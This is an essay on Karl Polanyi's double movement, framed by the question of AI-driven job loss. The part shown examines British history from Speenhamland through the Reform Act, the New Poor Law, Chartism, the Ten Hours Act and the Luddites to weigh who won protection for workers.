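# Karl Polanyi's double movement and AI-driven job loss: do workers win protection, and who leads?

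## What is Polanyi's double movement?

The double movement is the economic historian Karl Polanyi's name for a pattern he found in the nineteenth century. As markets spread into more of life, people put up laws, associations and other barriers that held them back. Polanyi (1944), in *The Great Transformation*, took most of his evidence from Britain, the first industrial country, and thought much the same had happened in every Western country by about 1900. He called the protective half of the pattern the countermovement. Asking whether job loss from artificial intelligence will bring protection for workers, and who will fight for it, is in effect asking whether a countermovement will form again.

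Polanyi (1886–1964) grew up in Budapest and spent the 1920s in Vienna as a senior editor of an economic weekly. There he came across the work of Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, two economists who wanted to restore the standing of free markets after the First World War. Polanyi was a socialist, and after Hitler came to power in 1933 the weekly asked him to resign. He moved to England, where he taught adult-education classes and learned English economic history in order to teach it. He wrote most of *The Great Transformation* in Vermont during the Second World War. The book is partly a reply to Mises, and Polanyi begins it by asking why a century of relative peace and growing trade, from 1815 to 1914, ended in world war, depression and fascism. He traces the collapse to early industrial England, where reformers set out to run a whole society through a self-regulating market, which he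 thought was impossible.

### An economy run by prices

Polanyi used "self-regulating market" to mean an economy in which prices alone determine what people produce and what each person earns. All income must come from selling something. Workers sell labour for wages, landowners sell the use of land for rent, and lenders sell the use of money for interest. The government may not fix these prices or interfere with supply and demand. It may act only to keep the markets working.

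Markets are very old, and Polanyi did not object to them. He claims that they played only a secondary role before the nineteenth century. A medieval town let its craftsmen sell cloth, but the guild limited the number of apprentices and set the wages. An English statute of 1563 required seven years' apprenticeship and had officials assess wages every year, and Parliament did not repeal those clauses until 1813 and 1814. Polanyi calls this kind of economy "embedded" because buying and selling have to fit around custom, religion, law and politics. In a market society, by contrast, "social relations are embedded in the economic system".

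Fred Block, the sociologist who introduced the 2001 edition, argues that Polanyi thought nobody had ever fully disembedded the economy from society, or could. Block compares the attempt to stretching a giant elastic band, which either snaps or pulls the economy back. He therefore calls it a misreading to say that capitalism separated the economy from society and that it stayed separate. Some of Polanyi's own sentences can be read that way, such as his statement that human society had become an accessory of the economic system. But Block's interpretation fits the first page of the book, where Polanyi calls the self-adjusting market a "stark Utopia".

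Polanyi's explanation of why people tried to create a self-regulating market starts with the machine. A merchant who handed out wool to cottagers risked little if supplies ran short, because the cottagers were the ones who lost work. A merchant who had paid for a factory full of specialised machinery could recover the cost only by keeping it running, so he had to be able to buy labour, raw materials and credit whenever he needed them. In a commercial society, that meant all three had to be for sale. Polanyi therefore attributed the damage to putting expensive machinery into an economy that already ran on buying and selling, not to machinery alone.

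### Labour as a fictitious commodity

Polanyi defined a commodity as something people produce for sale, such as cloth. Labour, land and money are not produced for sale. Labour is a human activity that is part of life, land is part of nature, and money is a token of purchasing power that banks or the state create. A market economy needs prices for all three, so it treats them as if they were made to be sold. Polanyi called them fictitious commodities. "Fictitious" refers to the assumption that labour can be handled like cloth, not to the markets, which are real.

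Block gives one reason why a market can't regulate labour the way it regulates cloth. When the price of cloth falls, people buy more and mills make less until the price recovers, but nobody can cut the production of workers when wages fall. Cloth can also be stored until its price rises, while a worker without a job has to eat in the meantime. Polanyi argued that an employer, or the market as a whole, cannot push labour power about, overuse it or leave it idle without doing the same to the person it belongs to. He wrote that people "would perish from the effects of social exposure" if the market alone decided what happened to them.

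Mises argued that workers could eventually find work if they stopped acting as trade unionists, asked for less, and changed their homes and occupations as the labour market required. Polanyi largely agreed with this account of how a labour market clears, but he saw it as an argument against such a market. A worker who does all this has no stable earnings or trade of his own and has to live wherever there is demand for his labour, and Polanyi did not think people could be expected to live that way.

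Some economic historians of Polanyi's day made a good objection, that real wages and population had both risen during the supposed catastrophe. Polanyi accepted that wages rose on the whole, but he replied that a social calamity is primarily a cultural event, which income figures don't capture. English country people lost the village, the craft and the settled family life that had given them a place, and they lost their self-respect as a result. He compared them with colonised peoples. In India, he argued, free trade broke up the village community and people starved in great numbers, even though the country gained economically in the long run.

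I find the reply plausible, but it is expensive.

If rising wages cannot count against a claim of dislocation, the theory loses its most obvious test. Polanyi describes dislocation vividly but gives no way to measure it, so someone still has to specify what evidence could count against the claim.

### From labour market to protection

The sequence begins in 1834, when Parliament ended the Speenhamland system. Under this system, many English parishes had used local taxes since 1795 to top up low wages, so that labourers could eat however little their employers paid them. Polanyi dates England's competitive labour market from 1834. After that, anyone able to work had to find a job or face the workhouse.

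Within about half a century, settled country people became migrants, and many of them ended up in factory towns where their incomes rose and fell with trade.

Protection followed so quickly that Polanyi describes it as almost simultaneous. Factory laws, trade unions and, later, social insurance protected labour. Tariffs on imported grain and laws that sheltered tenants protected land. Central banks protected money, and businessmen themselves wanted them because a general fall in prices could ruin a sound firm. Polanyi speaks of a double movement rather than a swing from one policy to another because the market kept growing for ordinary goods, which he considers genuine commodities, while people restricted it for the fictitious commodities of labour, land and money.

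In the last step, which admirers of the theory tend to skip, the protective measures impaired the market. A self-regulating market needs wages to fall when prices fall, and unions and unemployment insurance stop them from falling. Polanyi argued that unions and factory laws were meant to disturb the labour market and would have failed if they had not.

The measures also reinforced one another. Grain tariffs made food more expensive, so unions asked for higher wages, and manufacturers then wanted tariffs to cover the wage bill. In Germany, from the early 1880s, it became hard to remove any one measure without removing the others. Polanyi believed society could not do without protection, but he thought strains of this kind built up for decades and helped produce the deadlock from which fascism emerged.

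### "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not"

That sentence, from chapter 12, is probably the best known in the book. Laissez-faire is the doctrine that governments should leave the economy alone, and the first half of the sentence is a claim about how it came into force. Polanyi points out that the British cotton industry, the leading example of free trade, had grown with the help of tariffs, export bounties and indirect wage subsidies. The new poor law of 1834 needed a central authority to supervise relief across the country, and enclosing common land took many complicated laws. In the 1830s and 1840s Parliament was repealing old restrictions and, to support that, building a much larger administration.

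The other half is harder to establish, and Polanyi spends most of the chapter on it. His opponents, including Herbert Spencer in the nineteenth century and Mises in the twentieth, agreed that markets spread and protection followed. But they attributed the protection to impatience, greed and short-sightedness, and liberals of their kind blamed it on an alliance of trade unions, landowners and monopolists. They thought the market would have solved its own problems without the interference.

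Polanyi's first piece of evidence against the liberals' claim of a collectivist conspiracy is a list that Spencer drew up in 1884 to shame his fellow liberals. It includes food analysts paid out of local taxes, the inspection of gasworks, a ban on coal mines with a single shaft, and an act to stop the deaths of children whom sweeps sent up narrow chimneys. A single conspiracy is unlikely to have wanted such varied measures, and most of the politicians who passed them believed in laissez-faire. The jurist A. V. Dicey, also a liberal, looked for evidence that public opinion had turned "collectivist" before the laws were passed, and found none except the laws themselves. Liberals even called for state action themselves when unions or business cartels used their freedom of contract to restrict competition.

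Polanyi also compared countries. Factory inspection began in England in 1833, in Prussia in 1853, in France in 1874 and in Austria in 1883. Laws on compensation for injured workmen came in Germany in 1879, in England in 1880, in Austria in 1887 and in France in 1899. Militant Catholics backed factory laws in Austria, while enemies of the Church backed nearly identical ones in France. Polanyi concluded that industrial conditions had forced legislators to act, whatever they believed.

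This is strong evidence against a shared ideology. It is weaker evidence that each country responded independently to the same pressure, because Polanyi says two chapters later that the Continent adjusted to industry almost entirely by imitating English methods of protection.

Trade unionists meant to raise wages, and campaigners for factory laws meant to shorten hours. Polanyi calls these efforts "unplanned" in the sense that no common plan or doctrine joined them.

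### The speed of a change

In chapter 3, Polanyi makes a separate argument about time, using the English enclosures as his example. From the late fifteenth century, English lords fenced in open fields and commons and converted many of them to pasture because wool paid better than grain. Villages emptied, and the Crown used laws to fight the enclosures from the 1490s to the 1640s, but failed. Landlords evaded the laws by packing juries with their own servants, or by driving a single furrow across a field so that it would pass as ploughed. Later historians therefore judged the laws useless.

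Polanyi thought they had applied the wrong test. "The rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction", he wrote, and governments can often influence the rate when they can't influence the direction. What happens to a ploughman who loses his job depends on how fast such jobs disappear and how fast he can find other work. The wool from the new pastures did give work to cottage spinners and weavers, but people needed time to move into it. On this view, a protective law can succeed by slowing a change that it can't stop.

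Polanyi regarded enclosure as economic progress and as one of the origins of the later cotton industry. But he did not assume that the eventual benefits made up for the losses. If a change destroys houses and jobs, he thought we should count them as lost until someone shows that others have replaced them.

The historical evidence for this is thin. Polanyi concedes that the laws against enclosure never seem to have seriously obstructed it, yet he credits the Tudor and early Stuart kings with slowing it to a pace people could bear. These claims could both be true if royal courts and relief for the victims helped where the statutes failed. But he gives no figures for the pace of enclosure and no estimate of how fast it would have gone without the Crown. The nearest he comes to a comparison is Spain, where too many sheep ruined the soil.

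### Classes, and what they defend

In Polanyi's day, free-market liberals and popular Marxists both explained protection as the work of classes seeking financial gain. Polanyi argues against this view in Chapter 13.

Polanyi says that a war, a bad harvest or a new invention challenges society as a whole, but that particular groups respond, because the change affects them differently and they want different things done about it. To explain how a change came about, one has to name the groups that carried it out, but the reason it came about at all lies in what happened to everybody.

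Polanyi argues that a class wins when its cause also serves people outside it. Class interest alone does not determine whether a class gets what it wants. Grain farmers naturally want high prices, but that does not explain why they so regularly persuaded grain buyers to help raise them. The landed aristocracy of the Continent kept much of its influence long after it had lost its military and judicial work. Polanyi attributed this to its usefulness in slowing the effects of a free market in land, which did not require the aristocrats to be generous. He thought a class that serves only itself can rarely secure even its own interest for long. The classes themselves can also change, because a great change can dissolve an old class and create a new one during the struggle.

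Polanyi held that people act as a class mainly over standing, rank and security, and less over money. A tariff, for example, brings profits to the manufacturer and wages to his workers, but it also spares those workers the loss of status that comes with moving to a job at which they are less skilled. Many protective laws had no direct effect on anyone's income, such as one that required bakers to clean their bakehouses with hot water and soap every six months.

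Almost anyone may care about safety or the state of the neighbourhood, whereas only wage-earners will speak up for their wages. People have these wider interests as patients, commuters or mothers, and a church or a club can take them up as well as a union can. So people from different classes ended up on the same side without having agreed to it.

Polanyi argued that, in general, the trading classes promoted the market and the landed and working classes led the defence against it. By the trading classes he meant the manufacturers and merchants of the rising middle class, who gained the vote in the Reform Act of 1832. Their businesses did well when production and employment did well, so they came to believe that profit was good for everyone. He wrote that they had "no organ to sense the dangers" to family life, health or neighbourhoods, since that kind of damage did not show up in profits.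 Landowners and workers could see the damage but wanted different remedies. Landowners looked to the past, while workers could imagine new arrangements, and in a severe crisis the two groups might seek opposite solutions.

Polanyi did not treat this division as absolute. Businessmen asked for tariffs and central banks, and he thought every class had at some time stood for interests wider than its own. The defenders also did not act together or start from equal positions. In Britain the landowners resisted first, when most workers could not vote, and Chartism, the workers' own mass campaign for the vote, was defeated.

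## Who protected British workers, and what did the middle class do in 1832?

In chapter 14 of *The Great Transformation*, Polanyi says that landowners provided most of the early protection British workers received. He credits country squires with the first defence of the common people and Tory reformers with the factory laws, and he describes the labouring people as "hardly a factor". He argues that the task of protecting people falls first to rulers because they can enforce their decisions, and hardly any British workers had a share in government before 1867.

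The middle class of manufacturers, merchants, shopkeepers and professionals won the vote in 1832, after a campaign in which workers marched too. Two years later, the new Parliament took away the poor relief that many workers lived on. Whether the middle class betrayed the workers, and whether Polanyi was right about the landowners, depends on who did what at each step.

### Speenhamland, 1795

On 6 May 1795, at a time of great rural distress, the magistrates of Berkshire met at an inn in Speenhamland, near Newbury, and set a minimum weekly income that rose with the price of bread. When a gallon loaf (about four kilograms of bread) cost a shilling, every "poor and industrious person" was to have three shillings a week, plus one shilling and sixpence for his wife and for each other member of his family. If a family earned less than the minimum, the parish made up the difference out of the poor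 rate, a local tax on property.

Parliament never enacted the scale, but magistrates in other counties adopted it with somewhat different figures, until it operated over most of the countryside. Under the Elizabethan poor law, parishes already supported people who could find no work. The scale extended that support to people with jobs, an innovation Polanyi calls a "right to live".

The squires wanted to preserve the old rural order as factory towns drew labourers away. But almost everyone liked the system at first. Labourers knew they would eat, and farmers could cut wages because the parish would top them up. The ratepayers bore the cost but were slow to see how large it would become.

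In Polanyi's account, the landowners' protection ruined the labourers in the long run, a result he called "ghastly". Labourers received the same income whatever they earned, so they had no reason to please their employers, and employers had no reason to pay them more. Labourers worked less hard, and wages fell until even those who despised parish relief had to live on it. Polanyi adds that trade unions might have turned the system to the workers' advantage, because men with relief to fall back on can bargain harder, but the law banned unions for much of the period.

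The royal commission on the poor laws reported something close to this in 1834. It said that a labourer on allowance had "all a slave's security for subsistence, without his liability to punishment", and that once a man had more than three children, the allowance generally exceeded the average wage in a district where such relief was common.

Later historians found little support for this picture. Blaug (1964), in *The Poor Law Report Reexamined*, argued that the evidence does not suggest that the old poor law made farm workers less efficient, lowered their wages or caused the population to grow. He saw its allowances as a response to unemployment and very low pay in a countryside that lagged behind a fast-growing economy. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland*, by the sociologists Fred Block and Margaret Somers, draws on four decades of research and similarly concludes that the policy could not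 have had the consequences that people attribute to it.

If they are right, Polanyi accepted too much of his opponents' case and was wrong to claim that by 1834 the labourers themselves needed a free labour market. But his point about the landowners becomes stronger, because they would have been providing real protection. Parliament would also have abolished a system in 1834 that was doing some good.

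### How the Reform Act passed

Before 1832, at most three percent of the English population could vote. Many parliamentary boroughs dated from the Middle Ages and had since emptied. At Dunwich, on the Suffolk coast, the sea had taken all but one of eight parishes, yet the 33 or so voters still elected two MPs. In many small boroughs, a landowner chose the MPs. Apart from Liverpool, the big industrial cities outside London had none.

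Reformers disagreed about what should replace this. Mark Hovell (1918), in *The Chartist Movement*, traces the demand that every man have the vote to middle-class and aristocratic radicals of the eighteenth century. When the French Revolution turned violent, most of them dropped the demand, while working men took it up and kept it for the next forty years. After 1815 the middle class returned to parliamentary reform but asked for much less.

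The two groups campaigned together anyway. Thomas Attwood, a banker, led the Birmingham Political Union, which brought large crowds to peaceful meetings, and artisans in London and elsewhere formed their own organisations. When the Tory government fell in November 1830, the Whig leader Earl Grey formed a new one and promised the House of Lords a reform that would "prevent the necessity of revolution". The Whigs, mostly landed aristocrats, wanted to give the vote to "respectable" property owners, partly because they expected them to keep supporting aristocratic Whigs.

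On 22 March 1831 the House of Commons gave the Reform Bill its second reading by 302 votes to 301. Grey did not think he could get a reform through the Lords with a majority of one, so he asked the King for an election. The election raised the Whigs and Radicals from 220 to 289 of the 513 English and Welsh seats. The Lords still rejected the bill that autumn. On 12 October a crowd that the *Morning Chronicle* put at about 300,000, chiefly tradespeople and artisans, walked to St James's Palace behind their parish officers.

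In the last crisis, in May 1832, Grey offered to resign because the King would not promise to create enough new lords to pass the bill, and protests broke out across the Midlands and the North. Middle-class political unions and artisans' organisations both appear to have supported these protests and may have organised some of them. The King gave way, and the bill became law on 7 June.

The Act gave the vote in the towns to male householders whose property was worth at least ten pounds a year, which was more than most workers' homes were worth. In the counties it added tenants who paid fifty pounds in rent. It also moved seats from the emptied boroughs to the industrial cities and the counties. Nobody kept a national count of voters before 1832, so the figures for the old electorate are estimates. One historian counted about 344,000 people who voted in England in 1831, and another, allowing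 for those who did not vote, estimated that 410,000 to 450,000 were entitled to. After the Act, the electorate was between 620,000 and 800,000. Its share of the English population rose from two or three percent to between four and six. Polanyi notes that even in 1848 less than 15 percent of adult men could vote.

So workers had helped to win a reform that left most of them without the vote. Polanyi, however, writes that the English middle classes were strong enough to assert their rights alone, and that even in 1832 they did not look to the labourers for support. That is true of farm labourers, whom the Whigs never courted, but it is hard to reconcile with the artisans who marched in October 1831 or the crowds of May 1832.

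### Did unrest carry the Act?

Farm labourers took no organised part in the campaign, but they may have helped it unintentionally. In the Swing riots, between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, they burned hayricks and broke threshing machines across southern and eastern England. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, the economists Aidt and Franck (2015) asked whether voters who saw this violence nearby became more willing to accept reform.

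The question can be answered because nearly all the riots fell between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on the reform bill. Aidt and Franck located 2,818 riots and counted how many happened within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared each count with the share of that constituency's seats that Whigs and Radicals won in 1831. They allowed for how each constituency had voted in 1826, how its MPs had voted on an earlier reform proposal, whether a patron controlled it, and what its people did for a living.

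In the simplest version of the analysis, each additional nearby riot was associated with a 0.47 percentage point increase in the reformers' share of seats. The reformers' average share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. By Aidt and Franck's calculation, the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 percent. They say the riots account for about half of the increase, but by their figures it is closer to two-fifths.

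They also compared constituencies that had more than one riot with otherwise similar ones that had one or none. The reformers' share was about 14 points higher in those with more than one.

A third method used distance from Sevenoaks in Kent, near where the riots began. The riots spread along the roads, so places many days' walk away saw fewer of them, for reasons that had little to do with local politics. Using only the differences in rioting that this distance predicts, Aidt and Franck estimated an effect of about 2.5 points per riot, five times the simple estimate. This looks too large, because the average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which would imply a gain of 24 points, and the reformers actually gained fewer than 14. The method also assumes that distance from Sevenoaks affected the election only through the riots, which nobody can test directly.

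The checks support the direction of the effect, though not its size. The number of nearby riots did not predict the result in 1830, before most of the riots had happened. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away made no clear difference in 1831, which fits the idea that people reacted to what they had seen themselves.

The same economists, Aidt and Franck, got a different result in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, a later study of how MPs voted in March 1831, when the bill won a majority of one. They found that rural riots had no influence on the vote. Violence in the towns had some, but petitions, peaceful meetings for reform and self-interest mattered more. Members were more likely to support the bill if their constituencies were in counties that stood to gain seats. Two more votes against the bill would have defeated it, and the estimates suggest that it would have failed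 without these pressures.

The two findings are compatible, because a voter in a market town might see ricks burning nearby, while most MPs did not live in their constituencies. Together, the findings suggest that working people influenced the outcome in 1832 by frightening some voters and helping to persuade some MPs. Polanyi, who says very little about how the Act passed, underrates their influence. But influence over whether the Act passed gave them no say over its terms, which the Whigs wrote for property owners.

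### The New Poor Law, 1834

The reformed Parliament turned to the poor law almost at once. A royal commission had been investigating it since 1832, with the economist Nassau Senior among its nine members and Edwin Chadwick, a follower of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, as its secretary. The commission's report, quoted by The Victorian Web, recommended ending all "outdoor relief", meaning help given outside a workhouse, for people fit to work. The poor law bill passed its second reading by 319 votes to 20, according to FEE, an American free-market foundation that regards the report as a model inquiry.

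Polanyi explains the logic but does not share the admiration. The old law had spoken of "the poor" in general. The new one divided them into paupers, who were physically helpless and belonged in the workhouse, and independent workers, who lived on wages. This left out the worker who was fit and willing but had no job. By the commissioners' reasoning, the authorities had to refuse him relief at home even if he had done nothing wrong, because people would work for wages only if the alternative was hunger or the workhouse. Polanyi doubted that modern history contained "a more ruthless act of social reform". Ratepayers and employers gained most from it. Many of the neediest lost their relief and were too proud to enter a workhouse.

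Parliament changed the Poor Law's role considerably in 1834 but did not end poor relief. George Boyer, an economist at Cornell University, stresses that the law went on supporting the old, the sick, widows, children and the unemployed until the welfare state replaced it in 1948.

Polanyi says that the middle class "forced its way to power" in 1832 partly to remove Speenhamland, and he treats the allowances as the squires' own law. There is little sign, however, that the squires defended them in Parliament, as his account would lead us to expect. The Peel Web, a history website, notes that southern landowners still made up most of Parliament, and that many had turned against the allowances between 1815 and 1822, when low corn prices were hurting them. The cost of relief rose again between 1830 and 1832, and the Swing riots suggested that relief was not preventing unrest. Whigs and Tories already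 agreed that the poor law needed reform, which helps explain why only twenty members voted against the bill.

Landowners therefore set up rural workers' main protection, and a Parliament full of landowners later removed it. Polanyi partly admits this when he says that by 1834 people were generally convinced that anything would be better than Speenhamland. The middle class pressed for a labour market, but it didn't have to force one on unwilling landowners.

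### Did the middle class side with the elite?

Polanyi wrote that in 1832 the middle class took power, in a near-revolutionary way, from a landed class that had kept it out. He did not write, as a simplified version of this history says, that the middle class sided with the elite against the workers. During the campaign, the middle class opposed the House of Lords and most Tory landowners, while Whig aristocrats led and artisans marched alongside.

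The simplified claim fits the years after 1832 better. The new voters had a share in power, and the Parliament they elected refused for a third of a century to give workers one. Polanyi concludes that the idea of democracy was foreign to the English middle classes. He also says they settled in alongside the aristocracy so easily because aristocratic families accepted the richest newcomers. A successful manufacturer could therefore hope that his children would join the upper class.

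The elite was divided, so the middle class had no single group to join. Landowners and manufacturers fought over the price of grain until 1846, and some of the Tories who lost in 1832 later championed factory workers against factory owners. The middle class shared landowners' interest in protecting property and keeping down the poor rate, but its interest in cheap food conflicted with theirs.

Polanyi's comparison with the Continent helps to show when the middle class might side with workers. Industry arrived there about half a century later, when kings and nobles still shut the middle class out of government almost as firmly as they did the workers. Nobles did not marry their children to the children of merchants. The two excluded classes therefore had a common enemy, and university students helped to bring them together. Every step towards equal rights benefited both. Workers often fought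 the middle class's battles and were then, as the saying went, cheated of the fruits of victory, but they gained political experience.

Polanyi says that many Continental workers got the vote comparatively early and used it to win laws, and that they got social insurance much sooner than the English did. British workers relied more on trade unions, which founded their own party, whereas on the Continent socialist parties founded the unions. He thought both routes had much the same economic effect, because each stopped wages from simply falling with prices.

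Polanyi's contrast between Britain and the Continent is useful but too sharp. The events of 1830 to 1832 look much like his Continental pattern, since British workers also helped the middle class to win and did not get the vote themselves. The clearer difference came afterwards, when the British middle class had got what it wanted in one campaign and had little further need of working-class allies, while the middle class on the Continent remained politically excluded for longer.

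### Owenism and Chartism

After 1832 British workers tried two very different ways of protecting themselves. The first, Owenism, was named after Robert Owen, who ran a cotton mill at New Lanark in Scotland. Owen's wages were lower than those in some neighbouring towns, but he kept hours short, provided schooling and good housing, and kept paying workers when there was no work. The mill made a profit and attracted thousands of visitors. Bentham invested in it and earned a dividend.

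Owen's followers wanted to keep the machines and do without the capitalist employer. They opened co-operative shops and labour exchanges, where craftsmen traded using notes that stood for hours of work. The Operative Builders' Union tried to take over the building trade and issue its own currency. A larger federation of unions grew out of it and, by Polanyi's figures, briefly had almost a million members. One of its branches included the six farm labourers of Tolpuddle, whom a court sentenced to transportation in 1834 for swearing members into a union.

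The federation did not last, and Owen had no political plan because he rejected political action on principle. The consumers' co-operatives were the main survivors, along with much of the experience that went into later trade unions. Craftsmen and labourers had built the movement with little help from landowners, and Polanyi admired it. He called its loss of momentum the greatest single defeat of spiritual forces in the history of industrial England.

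Chartism (1838–1848) sought political reform first. The People's Charter made six demands: a vote for every man, a secret ballot, equal constituencies, annual parliaments, pay for MPs and no property qualification for them. Hovell says the Chartists saw such demands as a means to social and economic change, whereas earlier radicals had seen them as an end in themselves. He thought it natural for workers to revive the old programme once the hopes of 1832 had come to nothing.

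Historians still disagree about how far the Chartists wanted to go. Peter Gurney argues in *The Chartist Revolution* (2025) that they were trying to check market capitalism and replace it with a way of life based on co-operation, an idea they drew largely from Owen. He rejects the common reading of them as early liberal democrats, which rests on the fact that most of the six points later became law. Chartists ran their own schools, chapels, libraries and shops, and their national association had roughly 400 branches and 50,000 members. If Gurney is right, Chartism belongs at the centre of Polanyi's countermovement, as Polanyi himself thought. He wrote that the Chartists had fought for the right to stop "the mill of the market".

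The Chartists at first still sought middle-class support. In January 1838 the Leeds Working Men's Association called on reformers "of all classes" to form unions with it. Six members of Parliament sat with six London working men on the committee that drafted the Charter. But by then most middle-class reformers had taken up free trade in grain as their cause, and their organisation, the Anti-Corn Law League, competed with the Chartists for supporters. In Dumfries, League supporters tried to take over the local working men's association. During the strikes and lockouts of 1842, according to Gurney, the League's leaders were as alarmed as any landowner.

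Polanyi connects Parliament's refusal of the vote to the New Poor Law. A law that used the threat of the workhouse to make people accept wages could hardly survive if those people chose the government, so giving them the vote would have been "an act of lunacy" from its supporters' point of view. The historian and politician Thomas Macaulay asked Parliament to protect property by rejecting the Chartists' petition. In April 1848, when London expected a rising, the authorities had hundreds of thousands of citizens ready to serve as special constables. The Chartists dispersed peacefully, and within a year or two the movement had faded.

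When Polanyi calls the labouring people "hardly a factor", then, he means that they managed to decide little. He ranks Owenism and Chartism among the biggest social movements in modern history. But he thinks that a working class barely existed before 1834, because Speenhamland had prevented one from forming, and that the labour market then made the labouring poor into one.

E. P. Thompson argued almost the opposite in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). He thought that a class forms when people see that they share interests against someone else, and that English workers had done this by about 1832. They did it themselves, through radical societies, unions, chapels, newspapers and years of conflict with employers and the state. Hovell's older account supports Thompson, since it describes working men keeping the demand for universal male suffrage alive from the 1790s onward. People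 who had held to a programme through forty years of repression already knew what they had in common before the New Poor Law, though the law probably gave many others a reason to join them.

### The Ten Hours Act, 1847

The Ten Hours Act limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills to ten hours. It did not cover grown men, but many mills could not run for long without the women and young people, so men's hours tended to fall too. Karl Marx hailed the act as a victory for the working class, while Polanyi called it the work of "enlightened reactionaries".

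He had good grounds for this. Richard Oastler, the best-known campaigner, was a land agent who believed in the Church, the Tory party and tariffs on grain. Michael Sadler and Lord Ashley (later Lord Shaftesbury), who led the cause in Parliament, were also Tories. Polanyi thought them sincere but was less sure of the landowners behind them. The landowners feared that mill-owners, if they came to dominate the country, would demand cheap imported food, which would reduce rents and Church tithes. Parliament did repeal the tariffs on grain in 1846, one year before the Ten Hours Act.

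The middle-class voters of 1832 did little to help workers. In the first election after the Reform Act, Sadler stood in Leeds as the champion of the ten-hour day, but the new electorate chose Macaulay and a flax manufacturer. Most mill-owners opposed the limit, with support from economists who thought the state should not regulate hours.

Workers and Radicals helped create the campaign alongside the Tories. Textile workers in Yorkshire and Lancashire set up short-time committees, which raised money, held meetings, gathered petitions and found witnesses to describe conditions in the mills. In June 1831 a group of workers from Huddersfield walked to Oastler's house and agreed to work with him despite their differences over politics and religion. Radicals who disliked the Tories defended the arrangement. Henry Hetherington, a radical publisher, urged workers to back Oastler in Huddersfield in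 1837, writing, "Whig, Radical, and Tory are words: we look to acts". John Fielden, a Radical MP who owned one of the largest cotton firms in the country, finally carried the bill through the Commons in 1847.

Polanyi's own chapter contains evidence against his claim that the labouring people were hardly a factor. A few pages later, he mentions that Owenite "Regeneration Societies" had campaigned for factory laws. His description is accurate for Parliament, where workers had no members and needed landowners to move and pass the bill. But workers largely organised and sustained the campaign outside Parliament for sixteen years. The Act came from an alliance between these workers and propertied men with seats in Parliament, and each group had its own quarrel with the mill-owners.

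### The vote for better-off workers, 1867

In 1867 Parliament gave the vote to most male householders in the towns, including large numbers of working men, which roughly doubled the electorate. Farm labourers had to wait until 1884, and women until 1918.

Reformers were better organised by then than in 1831. In 1866 the Reform League, whose members were mostly working men, called a meeting in London's Hyde Park that turned into a large confrontation with the police. Some Liberals, most prominently Robert Lowe, opposed extending the vote because they feared government by the uneducated poor. A Conservative ministry eventually passed the reform. Benjamin Disraeli managed the bill in the Commons and hoped his party would get the credit.

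Polanyi says that the middle classes conceded the vote to better-paid workers only after those workers had accepted capitalism. By then skilled men had strong unions, had separated themselves from the poorest labourers and wanted industry to run smoothly, so the upper classes could be fairly sure that they would not use the vote to pursue ideas of their own. The Chartists had wanted the vote to stop the market from transforming their lives, but their successors got it only after that transformation was complete.

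The long refusal and the exclusion of the poorest both support this reading, but later events fit it less well. In 1871 and 1875, soon after urban workers got the vote, Parliament gave trade unions a secure legal standing and removed most of the criminal penalties for peaceful strikes. Polanyi holds that British workers first had sufficient protection from the labour market when the unions were recognised in the 1870s. The order of events doesn't prove that the vote produced these laws, but both parties now had to compete for working men's votes in the towns, and the new voters evidently had their own ideas.

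Factory laws and mass protest appeared within a few years of 1834, but on this dating the protection Polanyi considered adequate took about forty years.

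## What did workers who broke machines achieve?

Well before the factory laws, some British workers tried to protect their jobs and pay from machines. Cotton weavers petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage, textile workers calling themselves Luddites broke machines between 1811 and 1816, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing riots of 1830. Few of them objected to machinery as such. Carl Griffin points out in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that many of the machines they attacked had been in use for years, and that the attacks came when trade was bad or employers began using the machines in a new way.

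### The handloom weavers

Handloom weavers prospered at first because spinning was mechanized. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 powered machines had cut this to 300. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe the effect on weavers in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Yarn became cheap, but people still had to weave it by hand. Weaving was easy to learn and families could do it at home, so thousands took it up, including many former spinners. In 1806 the cotton trade had 184,000 handloom weavers, who earned about 20 shillings a week, twice the wage in a cotton factory.

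By 1820 they earned a little over 8 shillings, less than the factory workers. Their real earnings also fell by more than half, so price changes don't explain the drop.

Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom, which wove cloth in factories, for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, but their own figures don't fit this well. Pay had been falling since about 1800. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, or one for every 17 handloom weavers, and the early ones were hardly faster than a handloom. The number of handloom weavers was still growing and reached 240,000 in 1820. An overcrowded trade and the wartime loss of export markets probably caused much of the early fall in pay. The power loom then made recovery impossible. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 of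 them.

The weavers asked Parliament to set a minimum wage, which would not have stopped anyone from buying a machine. One of their petitions supposedly had more than 130,000 signatures. The Commons rejected a minimum-wage bill in 1808, and Griffin calls the committee that looked into the weavers' complaints "a toothless sop". When weavers held mass meetings in Manchester, soldiers shot two of them dead. The weavers then went on strike and won a 20 percent raise, but employers cut wages again when trade slowed in 1810.

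### The Luddites

The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, a probably mythical apprentice said to have smashed a knitting frame with a hammer. They worked in three trades, and *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) shows that their aims differed by trade.

In Nottinghamshire, where the attacks began in 1811, knitters quarrelled mainly over pay and quality with the hosiers, the merchants who supplied their work. Most knitters rented their frames. Some hosiers had begun using wide frames, an established machine, to knit flat cloth that they cut up and sewed into cheap stockings. This took less skill, so they could employ women and apprentices at lower rates. The knitters wanted the old rates of pay and properly made stockings. At first they only removed a part from the frames they objected to, which stopped the work without ruining the machine. When that failed, they smashed frames, often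 leaving the ordinary ones alone. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot".

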